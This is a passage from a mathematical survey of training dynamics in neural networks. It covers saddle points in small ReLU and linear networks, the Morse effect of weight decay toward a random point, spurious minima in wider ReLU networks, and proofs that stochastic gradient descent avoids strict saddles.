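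### Two ReLU units and a linear target

Non-strict saddles also appear in small ReLU networks on very simple tasks. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, train a network with two ReLU units to reproduce a linear function a·x of Gaussian inputs x. The network can do this exactly, because

a·x = max(0, a·x) − max(0, −a·x).

One unit has to respond along a with a positive output weight, and the other along −a with a negative one. Call the input vectors w₁ and w₂ and the output weights v₁ and −v₂, with v₁ and v₂ positive. Averaged over all Gaussian inputs, the loss then has two kinds of critical points:

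- the global minima, where v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a;
- a continuum of saddles, where v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca for any c > 0 or c < −1.

At a saddle with c > 0, both units point along a, and their difference is max(0, a·x). The network is right on half of the inputs and outputs zero on the other half, so its loss is ¼‖a‖². The Hessian there has d + 2 zero eigenvalues and d positive ones, where d is the input dimension.

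These points really are saddles. Keep v₁w₁ − v₂w₂ = a and open an angle φ between the two input vectors. The loss becomes

¼‖a‖² − v₁v₂·‖w₁‖·‖w₂‖·(sin φ − φ·cos φ)/(2π),

which is lower for every φ between 0 and π. But the drop is only of order φ³. For ‖a‖ = 1 and c = 1, an angle of 0.1 radians lowers the loss from 0.25 by about 0.0001.

Tinaz and colleagues plot a run with the output weights fixed at 1 and −1 that starts near 1.5a and stalls at such a saddle, with w₁ = 2a and w₂ = a. (The caption swaps the two vectors, but the swapped pair is not a critical point.) One stalled run does not show that a set of starts with positive volume leads to the saddles, and a short calculation points the other way. Set ‖a‖ = 1 and suppose both input vectors have the same small component h perpendicular to a. To leading order, gradient flow gives

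dh/dt = h²/(4πc²(c + 1)²).

The right-hand side is positive, so h grows and the path leaves the saddle, but very slowly. With c = 1 and h = 0.01, escape takes about 5,000 units of time, or 50,000 steps of size 0.1. This shows how a run can look stuck while it is escaping, but it does not prove that the saddles attract only a set of measure zero.

Their theorem instead shows that training from small weights never comes near the saddles. It assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs and that the number of examples is at least a constant times the input dimension. With high probability, gradient descent then converges to a global minimum at an exponential rate, in three phases.

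1. **Alignment.** While the weights are tiny, each step adds roughly ½ηv₁a to w₁ and −½ηv₂a to w₂. The two vectors soon point within 9 degrees of a and −a.
2. **Growth.** The output weights and the lengths of the input vectors grow exponentially until each product vᵢ‖wᵢ‖ reaches at least a quarter of ‖a‖. The angles stay small throughout.
3. **Refinement.** When the angle between w₁ and w₂ exceeds 90 degrees, the squared gradient norm is at least 0.05·min(v₁², v₂²) times the loss. This is a PL condition, and it makes the loss fall exponentially.

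At every saddle the two vectors are parallel. The proof shows that once they point in nearly opposite directions, they stay that way, so they cannot reach a saddle. The result covers only small initial vectors. With the constants in the proof, their length must be below about 10^(−357) when ‖a‖ = 1, which is smaller than any positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can represent. Tinaz and colleagues illustrate the phases with a run that started at a scale of 10^(−4), so the true requirement is probably far weaker.

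The assumption about signs matters more. With ordinary random initialization, the two output weights have the same sign half the time, and runs in the experiments got stuck only in those cases. The end points are local minima, although Tinaz and colleagues liken them to the saddles. If both output weights are positive, the network cannot output a negative number. The best non-negative approximation to a·x is max(0, a·x), with loss ¼‖a‖², and the stuck runs reach it. Small changes to the weights leave both output weights positive, so no nearby network does better. The probability that all output weights share a sign falls to one in eight with four hidden units and to about 0.2% with ten. Runs with more than two units typically reached a global minimum.

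The problem of Li and colleagues does not have this continuum of saddles. Its teacher has two ReLU units at most 90 degrees apart, both with output weight 1, and almost every starting point leads to the teacher's two vectors in one order or the other. A linear target corresponds to two units at 180 degrees with output weights of opposite signs, which is enough to create the continuum of non-strict saddles.

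### Saddles on kinks

Li and colleagues also had to handle the points where the loss has no Hessian, which in their network are those where a student vector is zero. They first prove that both vectors stay non-zero along almost every path. Then they multiply the loss by a smooth function that equals 1 where both vectors have moderate lengths and 0 near the points without a Hessian, and apply the strict-saddle theorem to the product. Countably many such functions cover all the strict saddles. The method works because the saddles lie away from the points without a Hessian.

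If a saddle lies exactly where second derivatives are missing, the definition of a strict saddle has to change. A direction in which the loss falls quadratically is not enough, as the once-differentiable functions that Musat and Boumal cite show. The following function on the plane has such a direction and still traps a large set of starts:

L(x, y) = x² − y² + 8x²y²/(x² + y²), with L(0, 0) = 0.

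The loss has a continuous gradient everywhere but no Hessian at the origin. Along the y-axis it equals −y², so it decreases away from the origin. Near the x-axis it is about x² + 7y², which is bowl-shaped. Every gradient-flow path that starts with |y| < 0.77·|x| turns towards the x-axis and converges to the origin. These starting points cover 42% of all directions.

A function with a Hessian cannot behave this way, because its second-order part is a single quadratic form. If that form is negative along the y-axis, it curves downwards in y everywhere, including near the x-axis. Without a Hessian, the loss can have a different quadratic form in each cone of directions.

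Damek Davis and Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy introduced the *active strict saddle* to exclude such cases. It is a critical point that lies on a smooth surface, called the active manifold, with three properties:

- along the surface, the loss is twice continuously differentiable;
- at nearby points off the surface, all subgradients have at least some fixed positive length;
- within the surface, the loss has a direction of negative curvature at the critical point.

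The function |x| − y² has an active strict saddle at the origin, and its active manifold is the y-axis. Off this axis the slope in x is 1 or −1, so a path reaches the axis in finite time. It then moves along the axis, away from the origin, under the smooth loss −y², unless it started with y = 0. The previous example has no active manifold at the origin, because its gradient shrinks to zero there from every side.

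Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that several proximal methods avoid active strict saddles from almost every starting point. At each step, these methods minimise a simpler model of the loss plus a penalty on the distance moved. The theory assumes that the loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes it convex. They also showed that if a weakly convex loss is semialgebraic, then after almost every small linear perturbation, each critical point is either a local minimum or an active strict saddle.

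Weak convexity allows kinks that open upwards, as in |x|, but not ones that open downwards, as in −|x|. ReLU networks have both kinds. In the two-weight network with a ReLU between its weights, the slope of the loss in a at (0, 1) drops from 0 on the left to −1 on the right. Adding a multiple of a² changes both slopes equally, so the drop remains and even this loss is not weakly convex. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* (2026) still lists avoiding active strict saddles beyond weak convexity as future work.

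## Networks for which all the conditions are proved

The perturbation result of Davis and Drusvyatskiy suggests removing non-strict saddles by changing the loss slightly at random. For networks with smooth activations, adding weight decay and a random linear term to the loss guarantees convergence to a local minimum. Proofs for the unmodified loss exist only for linear networks and a few very small ReLU networks.

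### Weight decay toward a random point

Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights toward zero. Suppose it pulls them toward some other fixed point c instead, so that training minimises

F(θ) = L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − c‖².

Expanding the square shows that this is ordinary weight decay plus the linear term −λc·θ and a constant. The following theorem then requires no assumptions about the architecture.

*Let L be non-negative with continuous second derivatives, and let λ > 0. For almost every c, gradient flow on F converges to a local minimum of F from almost every starting point, and the distance to the limit eventually shrinks exponentially.*

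The penalty bounds the weights just as ordinary weight decay does, now within distance √(2F(θ(0))/λ) of c.

The critical points of F are the solutions of

θ + ∇L(θ)/λ = c.

Let Φ(θ) denote the left-hand side. Its derivative matrix is I + H/λ, where H is the Hessian of L. This matrix is 1/λ times the Hessian of F, so a critical point of F has a singular Hessian only if the derivative of Φ is singular there. Let D be the set of all θ where the derivative of Φ is singular. This set does not depend on c, and the bad values of c are the points of the image Φ(D), which has measure zero by Sard's theorem.

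Sard's theorem has a short proof in this case. A bounded region of weight space can be cut into cubes of side s, and the number of cubes grows as 1/sⁿ as s shrinks. Near a point of D, Φ flattens at least one direction, so it maps a cube that meets D into a thin slab whose volume is a fraction of sⁿ that tends to zero with s. The total volume of the slabs therefore also tends to zero. D itself can have positive volume. For example, if a one-weight loss has curvature −λ on an interval, the interval lies in D, but Φ maps all of it to a single value of c.

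For every other c, the Hessian of F is invertible at all critical points, so F is a coercive Morse function. Gradient flow on such a function converges to a local minimum from almost every starting point, even if L is not analytic. The minimum has positive curvature in every direction, and the smallest curvature sets the exponential rate of convergence.

The same holds for gradient descent with almost every fixed step size, from almost every starting point where the step is small enough for the descent lemma to apply. The theorem covers convolutional networks and transformers with smooth activations and either squared-error or cross-entropy loss, provided any layer normalisation has ε > 0. It does not cover ReLU networks, because their losses are not twice differentiable.

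In practice c could be a Gaussian vector with a tiny variance, drawn once before training. The value c = 0 can be a bad one. In the two-weight network with λ = 1 and c = (0, 0), the only critical point is the origin, where the Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2. On the line a = b = s the flow is ds/dt = −s³, so the weights approach their limit only as t^(−1/2). If c = (δ, δ) for a small δ > 0, the only critical point is a = b = δ^(1/3), where the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is 3δ^(2/3). For δ = 0.001 the weights converge to (0.1, 0.1) at the rate e^(−0.03t). Exponential convergence can therefore still be slow, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the rate.

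The point c also affects which minimum the weights reach. With λ = 0.01, moving c from (0, 0) to (1, −0.5) shifts the two-weight network's minimum from about (0.995, 0.995) to about (1.51, 0.66). The smallest curvature at the new minimum is about 0.016, roughly the size of λ, so the flow quickly reaches the valley around ab = 1 and then drifts along it for a few hundred units of time.

Some training methods use the initial weights as c. The theorem does not cover this choice, because it assumes the start is drawn at random after c is fixed. It does apply if training instead starts from c plus a small independent random vector.

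### Separate decay coefficients and ordinary weight decay

Another way to make the loss Morse is to give each weight its own decay coefficient. *How regularization affects the geometry of loss functions* (Bottman, Cooper and Lerario, 2023) proves that adding the penalty ε₁θ₁² + … + εₙθₙ² makes the loss Morse for a generic choice of the coefficients, whatever the architecture, as long as the activation and the loss function are smooth. Mehta, Chen and colleagues had earlier proved a version for linear networks that covered only critical points with no zero weights.

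In the two-weight network, the Hessian at the origin is singular exactly when 4ε₁ε₂ = 1. These exceptional coefficients form a curve, which includes the bad case λ = 1 above, where ε₁ = ε₂ = ½. In the general theorem, "generic" means that the good coefficients contain the intersection of countably many open dense sets. Such an intersection is dense but can have measure zero, so the theorem alone does not imply that randomly drawn coefficients work. Sard's theorem does show that a random c works with probability one.

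Ordinary weight decay, which uses one coefficient for all weights, isn't enough to guarantee isolated minima in linear networks. Bottman and colleagues consider fully connected linear networks with squared error, in which every hidden layer has at least two units and is at least as wide as the input and output layers. If the best linear fit to the data is not constant, the loss with weight decay has a continuum of global minima for every small enough coefficient.

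The reason is a symmetry. Rotating the outputs of a hidden layer, and rotating the next layer's weights to compensate, changes neither the network's output nor the size of the weights. Take the network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that learns to copy its input, with penalty (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) and λ < 1. Its minima are

W₂ = √(1−λ)·R and W₁ = √(1−λ)·Rᵀ

for every orthogonal matrix R. They form two circles, one of rotations and one of reflections. Decay toward a small random c adds a term that varies along each circle like a cosine, which leaves one local minimum and one strict saddle on each.

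A loss that isn't Morse can still satisfy the conditions. Bottman and colleagues use −¼r⁴ + ½εr², where r is the distance from the origin in the plane, to show that some losses never become Morse under weight decay. For every ε > 0, this function has a circle of critical points at r = √ε. But its curvature across the circle is −2ε, so every point on the circle is a strict saddle, and almost no path converges to the circle. Circles of minima also don't prevent convergence if the loss is analytic, because the Łojasiewicz inequality still ensures that a bounded path converges to a single point.

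Bottman and colleagues conjecture that ordinary weight decay makes the loss Morse for feedforward networks with non-linear activations and enough training examples. Ordinary decay has only one number to vary, whereas c has one for each weight. Their appendix applies Sard's theorem to the single coefficient, but the proof requires the Hessian of L to have at most one zero eigenvalue at each critical point, which they note is not true of a typical network.

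As a step towards the conjecture, they propose that a network with a smooth non-linear activation and at least two training examples has no continuous rotational symmetry that moves a critical point. This is false for some datasets. With two examples and four inputs, a plane of input directions is perpendicular to both examples, and rotating every hidden unit's incoming weights within that plane changes no output. The symmetry is harmless here, because weight decay shrinks those components to zero and gives the loss positive curvature along them. They also state that a loss with such a symmetry can never become Morse under weight decay, but adding weight decay to a constant loss gives a single bowl, which is Morse. Neither objection refutes the main conjecture, which remains open.

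Bottman and colleagues show that deep networks still have whole families of degenerate critical points under the penalty that Xu, Rangamani and colleagues introduced, which is the product of the squared norms of all the layers. In networks with one weight per layer, this penalty depends only on the product of the weights. The origin of the three-weight network therefore remains a non-strict saddle. The penalty also does not bound the weights, since in the two-weight network (k, 1/k) has the same penalty for every k.

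### Bad minima that the penalty creates

The theorem guarantees a local minimum of F, and F can have bad local minima where L had only saddles. The network with one weight and a cubic activation, which gets stuck at w = 0 from every negative start, shows how little the guarantee can be worth. With decay toward zero its loss is

½(w³ − 1)² + (λ/2)w².

At w = 0 the slope is still zero, but the curvature is now λ, so this point is a local minimum with loss ½ for every λ > 0. With λ = 0.01, a local maximum at w ≈ 0.0033 separates it from the good minimum near 1, and every start below that maximum converges to 0. About half of all Gaussian starts converge to 0, as they did without the penalty, although the strict-saddle condition now holds.

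With λ = 0.01, the bad minimum disappears when c exceeds about λ/12 ≈ 0.0008, and then every start leads to the minimum near 1. For smaller c, including every negative c, the bad minimum remains, with a loss of about ½. If c is drawn from a symmetric distribution much wider than λ, the bad minimum remains about half the time, and if c is tiny, it almost always remains. At the threshold, the minimum and the maximum merge into a non-strict saddle, and this c is one of the exceptional values that Sard's theorem excludes.

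Weight decay can harm a network that trained well without it. In the three-weight network, almost every path reaches a global minimum of ½(abc − 1)². If we add (λ/2)‖θ‖², every path that starts within √3·λ of the origin converges to the origin instead, because the inward pull λ‖θ‖ there exceeds the outward push of the original loss, which is at most ‖θ‖²/√3. For λ = 0.01 this radius is only 0.017, so the problem arises only when the initial weights are very small.

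### Networks without weight decay

Without a penalty, each proof has to show by other means that the weights stay bounded and that training avoids every bad critical point.

| Network | Proof by | Main assumptions | Where almost every start leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one hidden layer | Chitour and colleagues | hidden layer at least as wide as the output, generic data | global minimum |
| Linear, one hidden layer | Bah and colleagues | inputs span the input space | global minimum |
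| Linear, two or more hidden layers | Bah and colleagues | inputs span the input space | lowest loss among matrices of some rank k |
| ReLU, one hidden layer, one input | *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* | straight-line target; the run converges to a low enough loss | zero loss |
| Two ReLU units | Li and colleagues | Gaussian inputs; two-unit teacher with an angle of at most 90° | global minimum |

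All the rows concern gradient flow except the one on straight-line targets, which concerns gradient descent with almost every step size.

### Linear networks

At a critical point, a linear network fits some of the singular values of the target and misses the others. Chitour and colleagues show that the loss there, apart from the part that no linear map can fit, is half the sum of the squares of the missed values. With the identity as input and diag(2, 1) as target, the loss at a critical point can therefore only be 2.5, 2, 0.5 or 0.

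With one hidden layer, every critical point above the lowest level is a strict saddle. Chitour and colleagues assume at least as many inputs as outputs, a hidden layer at least as wide as the output, and inputs and targets of full rank. They also assume that the singular values are distinct and that no two sets of them give the same loss, which is true of almost every dataset. The last assumption makes the critical points at each level a smooth surface, and the Hessian has zero curvature only along that surface. Almost every path that comes near the surface then falls below its level, and since there are finitely many levels, almost every path ends at the lowest. The covering argument for strict saddles works without the assumption about distinct losses, because it applies however the saddles fit together.

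Bah and colleagues take that route, and their theorem also allows a hidden layer narrower than the output. It covers autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a narrow layer. With such a layer, the global minimum can have a positive loss. For a single hidden unit and the target diag(2, 1), the best output is diag(2, 0), with loss ½. The output diag(0, 1), with loss 2, is a critical point, but turning both weight vectors together by an angle φ lowers the loss to 2 − sin²φ, so this critical point is a strict saddle.

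The conjecture that deeper linear networks reach a global minimum from almost every start is open, but Chitour and colleagues prove convergence to a global minimum from some starts. The loss converges exponentially to its minimum if no hidden layer is wider than the one before it and each conserved matrix W_(j+1)ᵀW_(j+1) − W_jW_jᵀ has at least as many positive eigenvalues as layer j + 1 has units. With three weights a, b and c, one per layer, the condition is |a| < |b| < |c|, which holds for one in six Gaussian starts. The conserved differences then keep b² above b₀² − a₀² and c² above c₀² − a₀², where the subscript 0 marks starting values. From (0.1, 0.5, 1), the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−0.47t).

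### ReLU networks that learn a straight line

*Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* considers networks with one input x in an interval, one hidden layer of N ReLU units and an output bias. The target is a non-constant affine function of x, and the loss is the squared error integrated over the interval. All critical points of the loss are known except those where some unit's input weight and bias are both zero.

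For the target x on the interval from 0 to 1, the loss at a critical point that is not a global minimum is 1/(12(n+1)⁴) for some even number n no larger than N. At n = 0 the network outputs the constant ½ and the loss is 0.083. At n = 2 the output bends at ⅓ and ⅔, with slopes ⅔, 4/3 and ⅔. It zigzags around the target with an error of at most 0.056, and the loss is 0.001. Every critical point with a zigzag output is a saddle with a direction of negative curvature.

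At the other local minima, every unit is dead, meaning that it is off throughout the interval or touches only its edge with an output weight of the wrong sign, so the network is constant. If every unit is dead at the start, only the output bias changes, and it converges to ½ if the step size is small enough. With Gaussian input weights and biases, a unit is off throughout the interval with probability ⅜. Every unit therefore starts dead 14% of the time in a network with two units and about 0.006% of the time in one with ten.

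At a saddle where a unit's kink lies exactly at the edge of the interval, the loss has no Hessian, because moving the kink inwards turns the unit on and moving it outwards turns it off. A unit that is off has zero gradient and never moves again, so a run that converges to such a saddle must end up with the unit on or exactly at the edge. The proof extends the gradient formula for the "on" side smoothly across the edge and applies a centre-stable manifold theorem to the resulting map. This map agrees with gradient descent along the run from some step onwards. Finitely many such extensions cover all the cases.

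Gradient descent avoids these saddles for almost every step size. The theorem leaves out a few flat saddles where every unit is off or at the edge. If N is even and a run converges to a loss below 1/(12(N−1)⁴), then for almost every step size and start the limiting loss is zero. With two units the threshold is 0.083, the loss of the best constant, so any convergent run that ends up better than a constant learns the line exactly. With ten units the threshold is 0.000013. This result assumes that the run converges, and it gives no way to tell from the start whether the final loss will be below the threshold.

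### Two ReLU units that learn two ReLU units

The result of Li and colleagues, from October 2026, needs no assumption about how the run ends. Their student outputs max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x), and the teacher's vectors v₁ and v₂ have length 1. Up to swapping the student's vectors, the critical points where both are non-zero are:

- the global minimum, where w₁ = v₁ and w₂ = v₂;
- a line of saddles where both vectors point along the bisector of v₁ and v₂, with lengths that add up to r₊;
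- a line of saddles where both point the opposite way, with lengths that add up to r₋;
- a saddle with one vector of length r₊ along the bisector and one of length r₋ opposite to it;
- saddles where the two vectors lean out of the teacher's plane by equal and opposite angles, if there are at least three inputs.

When v₁ and v₂ are at right angles, r₊ is about 1.51 and r₋ is about 0.10. Li and colleagues derive this list by first showing that at any critical point the parts of w₁ and w₂ outside the teacher's plane are parallel, which reduces the problem to at most three dimensions. They then show that two dimensions are always enough. All the saddles on the list are strict, which settles Yuandong Tian's 2017 conjecture for angles up to 90 degrees.

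From small weights, training heads for a saddle before it finds the minimum. While both vectors are tiny, they barely affect each other's gradients, and each turns toward the bisector at a speed inversely proportional to its length. Once they point along the bisector, their lengths r₁ and r₂ follow

dr₁/dt = dr₂/dt = ½(r₊ − r₁ − r₂),

so the sum approaches r₊ while the difference stays fixed. If the two vectors start with small and similar lengths, and neither points almost exactly away from the bisector, they approach the symmetric saddle where each has length r₊/2. The smaller the start, the closer they get.

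For perpendicular teacher vectors, the loss at this saddle is about 0.088, compared with 0.66 at zero weights. The network has learned the average direction of the teacher's two units but has not separated them. The curvature is −0.60 in the direction that splits the student's vectors within the teacher's plane, −0.30 in each direction that splits them out of the plane, and zero along the line of saddles.

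Almost every start, large or small, leads to (v₁, v₂) or (v₂, v₁). The general proof uses the stable manifold theorem, but a simpler argument rules out convergence to the saddles for half of all Gaussian starts. If w₁ and w₂ start on opposite sides of the hyperplane midway between v₁ and v₂, they stay on opposite sides, and the path stays at least a fixed distance from the saddles outside the teacher's plane. The convergence theorem does not cover gradient descent with finite step sizes or a finite dataset.

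### Spurious minima in larger ReLU networks

With more than two units, the same kind of loss can have spurious local minima. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved this in 2018, with computer assistance, for the case where student and teacher both have between six and twenty units and the teacher's vectors are perpendicular. If a local minimum has positive curvature in every direction, gradient descent converges to it from every start in some ball around it, so a random start has a positive probability of ending there, and theorems about saddles cannot rule this out.

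Huang and colleagues sort these minima by the number of student units that point away from the teacher vector they should match. The remaining units change their directions and lengths to offset the error. This cancels the gradient, so gradient descent does not turn the misdirected units around. The number of misdirected units determines the loss, which is why the runs end at a few distinct values. The classification assumes a symmetric form for the solutions and relies on numerical checks. It does not prove that the list is complete.

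The table splits their simulated runs for the 17-unit teacher by family.

| Misdirected units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

About 4% of the runs with 17 units and 19% of those with 18 ended in none of these families.

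Extra width helps by turning minima into saddles. Replacing a unit w by two units tw and (1−t)w, with t between 0 and 1, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a minimum of the smaller network becomes a line of critical points of the larger one. The two units can then move apart, which may lower the loss. For example, a student with a single unit has its minimum at r₊ along the bisector, and splitting that unit gives the line of strict saddles that Li and colleagues found for the two-unit student. In 2021 Safran and co-authors proved that adding a unit can give spurious minima negative curvature in larger networks too. Huang and colleagues tested this by adding small random perturbations to spurious minima. With 17 student units, gradient descent returned to the minimum, but with an extra unit it moved away.

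Splitting units does not remove every poor local minimum. With 18 units, the family of minima with one misdirected unit disappears, but more runs end with four misdirected units than before. According to Huang and colleagues, these minima exist only in the wider network and are not copies of the smaller network's minima with an idle unit attached. An analysis of split units therefore cannot find them.

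The training method also affects how often runs reach the global minimum. When the output weights were also trainable, 13.24% of runs with 17 units reached it, compared with 67.91% with 18 and 99.48% with 19. When each student vector had a fixed length, the shares were 14.12% with 17 units and 58.35% with 18, and the runs with 19 units had not converged after 12 million steps.

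## Training with random mini-batches

Most training computes the gradient on a mini-batch, a few examples drawn at random, instead of the whole dataset. Write L₁, …, L_m for the losses on the single examples, so that L is their average. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with batches of one example repeats

θ ← θ − η_k∇Lᵢ(θ),

with a fresh random i at each step k. Averaged over i, this is a gradient descent step on L, but each actual step descends a different function.

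### Why the earlier proof does not carry over

The proof for gradient descent relies on the behavior of a single update map near a fixed point. A saddle of L is a fixed point of gradient descent, but usually not of the updates for single examples. Take the network with one hidden unit and two outputs, whose weights are a, b₁ and b₂, and replace its target (1, 0) by two examples with targets (1, 1) and (1, −1). This changes the average loss only by a constant, so (a, b₁, b₂) = (0, 0, 1) is still a strict saddle. At that point the gradient is (−1, 0, 0) for the first example and (1, 0, 0) for the second. With η = 0.1, SGD therefore moves from the saddle to (0.1, 0, 1) or (−0.1, 0, 1).

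The curvatures differ too, with the mixed second derivative in a and b₂ equal to −1 for the first example, 1 for the second and 0 on average. The updates have no common fixed point or set of unstable directions, so the centre-stable manifold theorem doesn't apply.

### Convergence with shrinking steps

At a constant step size, the noise usually keeps the weights moving forever. Suppose a single weight w has the loss ½(w − y)², where y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average loss has its minimum at 0, but with a step size of η = 0.1 the weight fluctuates around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the step size at step k is η_k = 1/k, then w after k steps is the average of the first k values of y, which converges to 0.

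Convergence proofs therefore let the steps shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, since otherwise the weights could stop anywhere. Dereich and Kassing (2024), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes for Łojasiewicz-Landscapes*, consider steps proportional to n^(−r) with ½ < r ≤ 1. The noise must average to zero at each step, and its size, measured by its q-th moment for some q ≥ 2, may change like n^s. If the loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality near every critical point and

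r > ⅔(1 + s) and q > 1/(2r − s − 1),

then, with probability one, the weights either converge to a single critical point or fail to stay bounded. With a finite dataset and bounded weights, the noise is bounded, so s = 0 and any q will do. The condition is then simply r > ⅔. Vladislav Tadić had earlier needed r > ¾.

A rough estimate shows where ⅔ comes from. The noise in step n raises the loss by an amount of order η_n², so it adds about n^(1−2r) between steps n and 2n. Time advances by about n^(1−r) over the same steps. The distance travelled is at most the square root of the product of the elapsed time and the loss used up, so the added loss allows movement of order n^((2−3r)/2). The sum of these distances over n, 2n, 4n and so on is finite exactly when r > ⅔. Dereich and Kassing also cite a continuous-time counterpart at r = ⅔ that circles a sphere forever, so the bound is probably hard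 to improve in general. If the set of critical points contains no curve, r > ½ is enough and the inequality isn't needed.

The theorem also covers a form of momentum in which the friction per step shrinks with the step size. It does not establish whether the limit is a minimum or a saddle, and it assumes that the iterates stay bounded. Dereich and Kassing note that SGD stays bounded if the loss grows in every direction and its gradient is Lipschitz, but the gradient is not Lipschitz for most networks.

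*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, October 2026) proves that the weights θ stay bounded for linear networks with N layers and squared error when the penalty λ(½‖θ‖²)^β, with β at least N, is added to the loss. On any batch, the gradient of the squared error grows at most like ‖θ‖^(2N−1), while the penalty's gradient grows like ‖θ‖^(2β−1). For β > N, the penalty's pull toward zero therefore outweighs the squared-error gradient on every batch once the weights are large. For β = N, this also holds if λ is large enough.

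The step sizes must be a small constant times a sequence b_k whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The gradient then tends to zero and the weights approach the set of critical points. Nguegnang and colleagues don't prove that the weights converge to a single point, but Dereich and Kassing's theorem implies that they do if β is a whole number and b_k = k^(−r) with r > ⅔, because the loss is then a polynomial and the weights are bounded.

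Ordinary weight decay has β = 1, which is too small for the theorem to cover any network with two or more layers, and the case without a penalty is open. The theorem also permits only tiny steps. In the three-layer test with β = 5 and λ = 10^(−5), the first step is about 0.00003. Runs with β = 2 and a first step of 0.9 also stayed bounded. With three or more layers, the penalty is too flat at the origin to change the Hessian there, so the origin remains a non-strict saddle.

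### Noise that pushes in every direction

Pemantle's approach from 1990 uses the noise itself to exclude saddles. Let y be the displacement from a strict saddle along a direction with curvature −κ, and let ξ_k be the random push in that direction. Close to the saddle,

y_(k+1) = (1 + κη_k)·y_k + η_kξ_k.

Write P_k for the product of the growth factors up to step k, which tends to infinity because the steps have an infinite sum. Dividing by P_k and letting k grow shows that y can tend to zero only if

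y₀ = −Σ_k η_kξ_k/P_k.

For training to converge to a saddle point, the random pushes from the mini-batches would have to cancel the starting displacement exactly. If the pushes are independent coin flips, for example, their sum takes any given value with probability zero.

The usual assumption is that the noise is *uniformly exciting*, meaning that for some constant b > 0, at every step and in every direction, the expected push in that direction is at least b, counting pushes the opposite way as zero. Under this assumption and with shrinking step sizes, Mertikopoulos and co-authors proved in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) that SGD avoids strict saddles with probability one from every starting point. Unlike the deterministic theorem, theirs also rules out runs that approach a curve of strict saddles without settling at one of them.

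Training often violates the assumption. The m noise vectors ∇Lᵢ − ∇L add up to zero, so they span at most m − 1 dimensions. If there are at least as many weights as examples, the noise is zero in some direction. For example, *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares the roughly one million training images of the ImageNet benchmark with the more than ten million weights of a standard vision transformer. In the three-weight example above, the noise at the saddle changes only the weight a.

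Mini-batch noise can also shrink to zero as the weights approach a critical point. This happens when every example's gradient is zero at that point, as it is where the network fits every example and, for any data, at the origin of the two-weight network.

At kinks in the loss, noise can make the weights converge to a point that is not a minimum. *Stochastic Subgradient Descent at Sharply Repulsive Points* gives a loss and a bounded noise for which this happens with probability one. Gaussian noise prevents it if a generic linear term is added to the loss.

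### Fixing the sequence of batches

The equation for y₀ can also rule out saddles without any assumption about the direction of the noise. For a fixed sequence of pushes, whether large, small or zero, only one value of y₀ satisfies the equation, and a random start almost never has that value. Qiu and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea.

1. Fix the whole sequence of batches before choosing the start. SGD is then a deterministic sequence of maps.
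2. Place the saddle at the origin. Near it, the gradient of batch k is b_k + (H + J_k)θ plus smaller terms, where b_k is the batch's gradient at the saddle, H is the Hessian of L and J_k is the batch's deviation from H.
3. Let S_k be the sum of η_jJ_j over all steps j from k onwards. It exists for almost every sequence, because the deviations average to zero and the steps shrink fast enough. In the coordinates (I − S_k)θ, the deviations cancel up to small terms, and the linear part of every step is I − η_kH.
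4. All the steps now have the same unstable directions. A path that stays near the saddle must satisfy an equation like the one for y₀ in each of them, with the non-linear terms included. A fixed-point argument shows that for each position in the other directions there is exactly one solution. The trapped weights therefore lie on a graph without volume.
5. Trace this graph back to the start through the finitely many earlier updates, and cover all the strict saddles with countably many balls, as for gradient descent.

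For almost every sequence of batches, the set of starting points that lead to a strict saddle has measure zero. A starting point drawn from a continuous distribution, independently of the batches, therefore has probability zero of leading to a strict saddle. For a finite dataset and step sizes proportional to n^(−r) at step n, the theorem covers ½ < r ≤ 1.

Qiu and colleagues also assume that the gradients of all the examples are Lipschitz with a common constant K and that the steps are below 1/K, which again excludes most networks. Only the tracing back in step 5 uses this assumption, and that step works as long as each update is non-singular. If the losses are twice differentiable and the steps are αn^(−r), every update is non-singular for almost every α, because there are only countably many combinations of step and batch to check. The Lipschitz assumption is then unnecessary.

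Together with Dereich and Kassing's theorem, this gives a version of the two-part argument for SGD. Suppose the loss on each example is real-analytic, every critical point of L is a local minimum or a strict saddle, and the step size at step n is αn^(−r) with ⅔ < r ≤ 1. Then for almost every α and almost every starting point, with probability one, SGD either converges to a local minimum or its weights do not stay bounded.

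Qiu and colleagues prove a similar result for losses with a convex penalty that has kinks, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Their variant of SGD handles the penalty with a proximal step. It avoids active strict saddles without perturbing the loss, although this proof does need Lipschitz gradients.

### Random reshuffling

Training code commonly shuffles the dataset before each pass and then uses every example once. The examples left in a pass depend on those already used, so theorems that require independent samples don't apply. Qiu and colleagues treat the whole pass as one step.

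At a saddle of L, the gradients of the examples add up to zero, so a pass through the examples that starts there moves the weights by an amount of order η², compared with order η for a single update. In the three-weight example with η = 0.1, the update on the first example moves the weights from (0, 0, 1) to (0.1, 0, 1), and the update on the second moves them to (−0.01, 0.01, 0.989). If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, these displacements also have a finite sum for any order of the examples, random or not, so the rest of the proof still applies.

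The resulting theorem requires step sizes η_k of at most 1/(4mK), whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. Under these conditions, SGD with reshuffling from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle.

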